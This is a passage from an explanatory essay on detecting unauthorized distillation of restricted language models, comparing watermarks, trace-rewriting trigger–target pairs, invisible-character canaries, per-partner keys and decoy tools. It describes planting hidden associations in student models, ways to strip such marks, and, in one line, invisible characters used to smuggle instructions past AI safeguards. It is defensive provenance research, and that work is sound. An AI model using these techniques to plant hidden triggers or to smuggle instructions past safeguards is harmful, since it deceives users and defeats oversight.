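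Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. When all the training text was marked and the test used only the student's answers, a watermark based on the previous token gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴, while one based on the previous four tokens gave about 0.04. The student sees each longer combination of tokens less often, so it learns less from it. SynthID-Text also uses the previous four tokens, so a provider can't assume that a watermark chosen for tracing text will also be detectable in a student trained on that text.

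Further training weakens the trace but may not remove it. In one test, 10% of a student model's training data was marked text. After a second round of training on human-written text, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸.

### Choosing words the student will learn

A stronger watermark leaves a stronger trace but makes the teacher's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) seeks a better trade-off by using a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, to estimate which nudges a student would learn from most.

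Let q be the probability that the proxy gives a word, and G the total probability it gives to all green words. The method adjusts the teacher's score for the word in proportion to

q × (1 − G) if the word is green, and −q × G if it is red.

Suppose the proxy gives 60% to one green word, 1% to another and 39% to a red word, so G is 0.61. The adjustments are about +0.23, +0.004 and −0.24. A plain green list would boost both green words equally. The new method barely changes the unlikely word and concentrates on a choice that is likely to come up again for the student.

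To test a student, the provider measures how often it prefers green words over n distinct contexts. If g is the observed share and γ the share expected by chance, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

If half of all words are green by chance and the student picks green ones 51% of the time, 5,000 contexts give a p-value of 0.37, which is too high to count as evidence. With 50,000 contexts, the same 51% gives a p-value of about 1 in 22,000.

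Xu and colleagues tried this on school maths problems, open-ended chat and short programs. At equal teacher accuracy on the maths problems, their method gave a p-value of 0.01, against 0.09 for a plain green list. They also trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic case, where the tester sees only the student's answers and the proxy is a different model from the student, their method caught 55% of the marked students and flagged none of the unmarked ones, while the green list caught 24% of the marked students.

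That is a real improvement, but it isn't good enough to justify accusing a partner. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the provider would have to rely on the formula to claim a lower one. In these trials, false alarms were never more common than the formula predicted.

The mark also made the teacher less accurate. The teacher got 67% of the maths problems right at this setting, and the same model got about 89% without a mark in another group's tests. The two groups measured accuracy differently, so the gap may not all be due to the mark, but no bank would pay for a Mythos that had lost close to 20 points. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only their answers to requests that they already suspect. The student would then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and Xu and colleagues found that the signal fades as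 the marked share falls.

### Planting an association in the reasoning

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, mark the teacher's outputs with a secret pair, a trigger and a target, instead of word statistics. A second language model rewrites some of the teacher's reasoning to mention that the trigger equals the target. A student trained on enough rewritten answers will complete the pair when asked about the trigger. The researchers rewrote 10% of the teacher's answers to maths problems and compared the method with a plain green list applied to every answer.

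| Student | Found with 5 questions | Found with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions | Green list found with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 98% | 100% | 0% | 88% |

The green list's poor result is consistent with the work of Sander and colleagues, who scored 600,000 tokens when they had only the student's answers. Twenty questions produce far too little text for a statistical test, but they are enough to test whether a model can complete a secret pair. Using few questions helps if the suspect sells access to its model and might notice an unusual customer.

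The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.76% to 90.98% after rewriting to add the mark, but the model doing the rewriting, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the teacher and could correct some of its mistakes. The provider of a restricted model either has no stronger model to do the rewriting or would have to use one that is even more tightly restricted. A weaker rewriter might add errors.

Ma and colleagues also tried to clean the answers before training. Deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign left a detectable mark and hurt the student's maths more than anything else they tried. Paraphrasing made the mark easier to detect, probably because it kept the association and repeated it in new words. They conclude that cleaning thorough enough to remove the mark would also destroy the reasoning the distiller wanted. I don't think their experiments show that this holds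 for a well-funded lab, since the paraphrasing tool dates from 2021 and none of the attacks used a strong current model to delete statements that don't help solve the problem.

### Canaries in training data

The secret pair is a form of canary content. The best-known canary in AI is a public one in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 test tasks for language models. Its files carry a notice that benchmark data should never appear in training data, followed by a random identifier with more than 10³⁶ possible values. Developers can search for the identifier and filter the files out.

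In 2024, users reported that the base version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recite the BIG-bench identifier. A model can't guess such a number, so text containing it must have been in the training data of both. But the identifier also appears in forum posts, papers and other datasets, so a model could have learned it without seeing any of the test tasks. The evidence for GPT-4 is stronger, because OpenAI's 2023 technical report states that parts of BIG-bench were included in the training data by mistake. A model that can't recite the identifier may still have been trained on the tasks, since a developer can delete the line containing it and keep the rest.

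A provider looking for copying needs a canary that nobody else has seen, and a way to calculate how often an innocent model would appear to know it. Li, Ghozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, hide theirs in invisible characters, which computers store but don't display. Each mark has two halves, a cue and a reply, placed in alternating parts of the document. The test works as follows, here with 1,000 marks:

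1. A trusted third party draws 1,000 marks at random.
2. The owner of the documents picks one at random, hides it in them before release, and never releases the other 999.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner sends it text containing the cue and counts how often the reply comes back. The owner does the same for each of the 999 reserved marks.
4. The owner ranks all 1,000 marks by their counts, with ties counting against the released one.

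If the model never learned from the documents, the released mark is one random string among 1,000, so it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Unlike a watermark's p-value, this figure does not depend on any assumption about how the model chooses words. It does depend on the owner having picked the released mark at random and kept the reserved marks secret, so Li and colleagues want a third party to keep a record.

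Two models with seven billion weights each were trained on blogs, poems and news articles. With 50 marked documents in the training data, a single prompt produced the hidden reply between 43% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of text. When real marks were ranked against 99 reserved ones, the real mark came first in 96.7% of cases. More than 100,000 prompts produced none of the reserved replies.

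The paper also estimates the chance of missing a marked collection, but some of its estimates are far too low. For one model and 40 marked news articles, the estimate was about 10⁻²⁵, yet one of the five marks in that group produced no replies in the ranking test. The calculation treats every prompt as an independent chance to detect the mark, but the model sometimes doesn't learn a mark at all. A more realistic figure for these experiments is about one failure in 30.

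A mark that the student was never trained on would still rank first among 100 by chance 1 time in 100. To test 200 partners and keep the total risk of a false match within 1%, the provider would need to compare about 20,000 marks. At 50 prompts per mark, that is a million prompts, more than DeepSeek allegedly sent in its whole campaign against Claude. A provider that has the student's weights can run the prompts on its own computers, but a company selling access to its model would probably notice that many.

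Invisible characters are also easy to remove. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering or paraphrasing defeats the method, though neither causes false accusations. Attackers have used invisible characters to smuggle instructions past AI safeguards, so a security team that found them in code from Mythos, a restricted hacking model, would have good reason to treat them as an attack.

### Whose outputs trained the student

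The methods described so far test whether a student model learned from the provider's outputs. To identify which partner supplied those outputs, the provider would normally give each partner its own mark in advance.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the closest published experiment in *Leave No Trace*, using a method called TRACE. They rewrote a set of medical questions and answers and a set of school maths problems with SynthID-Text, using a different key for each, and trained one model on both. They then asked the model questions from each set and scored only the words where the model had the most choice. The medical key gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁹ on the medical answers, and the maths key gave about 10⁻⁴⁴ on the maths answers. Each key gave a p-value of 1.0 on the other set.

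This shows that one student model can carry two marks, and it is encouraging that the method works with a SynthID-Text mark. But medicine and school maths are easy to tell apart, whereas two banks using Mythos to check the same software would get similar text. Their keys would often favour different words in the same place, so the student would learn a blend of the two preferences and each trace would be weaker.

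I would also not take p-values like 10⁻¹²⁹ literally. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 12 combinations of model and dataset where the model had not been trained on marked text. None gave a false alarm, but six of the 12 p-values were 0.98 or higher, and an accurate test would give a value that high only about once in 50 tries. The formula evidently misjudges how much scores vary. In these cases the error made false alarms less likely, but it may not always do so.

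To fix this with the ranking test, the provider could draw 20,000 keys at random, use 200 of them for its partners, and score the student's answers with all 20,000. A partner's key would count as a match only if it scored higher than every unused key. If the questions themselves carry no mark, the provider can score the same answers with every key, so this test needs no extra questions, unlike the canary version.

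Sander and colleagues tested the other way of identifying a recipient, which is to hide a number in the teacher's text. They recovered numbers of 8, 16 and 32 bits from students' answers, more accurately when the number was shorter and a larger share of the training text was marked. They suggest that the number could identify a particular user. In this test, though, the provider had the text that the student was trained on.

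A provider with that much information might not need recipient marks. It could run the test separately on each partner's logged answers and look for one set that gives a far stronger signal than the rest. When 5% of the student's training text was marked and the tester had the student's weights, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if almost none of the logged text had been used in training and below 10⁻³⁰ if a tenth of it had. Nobody seems to have tried this with several partners, and those with similar logs would be hard to tell apart.

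Mixing outputs from several partners dilutes each mark. If 10% of a student's training text came from Mythos, in equal parts from five partners, each partner's mark would cover only 2%. On Sander and colleagues' figures, that is enough to detect the mark if the provider still has the logs, but probably not if it doesn't. Mixing can hide the leakers, but it doesn't implicate anyone else, because it doesn't create the mark of a partner who didn't leak.

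Canaries are less affected by mixing. Li and colleagues put 50 different marks into one training set, each in 40 to 60 documents, and the models still returned the replies more than 80% of the time on average. Adding unmarked documents didn't reliably weaken the marks either, even when the marked share fell to 0.25%. This is probably because ordinary text doesn't train a student on what should follow a string of invisible characters, whereas it constantly trains the student to use red words.

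Filtering is the more serious problem. If a distiller paraphrases every answer before training, almost none of a statistical watermark reaches the student. A student trained only on a teacher's grades, as some of the requests to Claude suggested, has no marked sentences to copy.

Even when a match is clear, innocent explanations need to be ruled out. A student model can carry a bank's mark because it learned from reports that the bank properly shared and others later published. The general Claude mark is even weaker evidence, because much marked text is now on the web, where any company's crawler can collect it. A faint trace in a new model could therefore come from web crawling alone.

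### Decoys and the harm to honest partners

Some defences aim to damage the student model as well as mark it. In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Programmers who read it reported a setting that adds decoys to the list of tools, such as file search, that each request tells the coding agent it may use. The decoys reportedly described tools that don't exist, so a model trained on recorded traffic would learn to call them.

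The code is evidence that Anthropic built such a setting, but it does not show how often the setting was on or whether it degraded anyone's model. A decoy tool could also serve as a canary, since a student model that tries to call the invented tool has probably learned from the recorded traffic. This works only while the tool's name is secret. Once programmers had posted the code, models could learn the names from ordinary web pages, as they did the BIG-bench identifier.

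Decoy tools do little harm to honest users, who never see them and whose software can ignore a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Changing the answer itself can do more harm. A second version of Ma and colleagues' rewriting method makes answers bad to learn from, and it cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% while keeping the teacher's final answers correct. A correct final answer may be all a user wants for maths homework, but a security partner reads the reasoning to decide whether a patch is safe to install, and a doctor does much the same with advice about a dose. If the reasoning is spoiled, either of them could reject a right answer, or learn the bad reasoning and apply it to the next case.

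*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of failures in earlier defences. One left ungrammatical strings of repeated words in the teacher's reasoning, and another produced plausible-looking sentences that a reader couldn't follow. Hartman and colleagues argue that such failures make users trust the provider less and also alert the distiller. Their method, TraceGuard, interferes only with the few sentences in which the model plans its next step or doubts an earlier one, on the grounds that these guide the reasoning without adding to its content. That may be true of a maths problem, but someone reading a vulnerability report relies on sentences like "wait, I made a mistake" to know which earlier finding to ignore.

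For a restricted model, the provider would do better to limit its marks to choices that leave every statement true, such as which of two equally good words to use or what harmless message a demonstration writes to a file. The provider can disclose this practice to partners in the contract without revealing the key. If it ever spoils answers on purpose, it should exempt any partner it has allowed to train on them, because the spoiled answers would damage that partner's model as much as a thief's.
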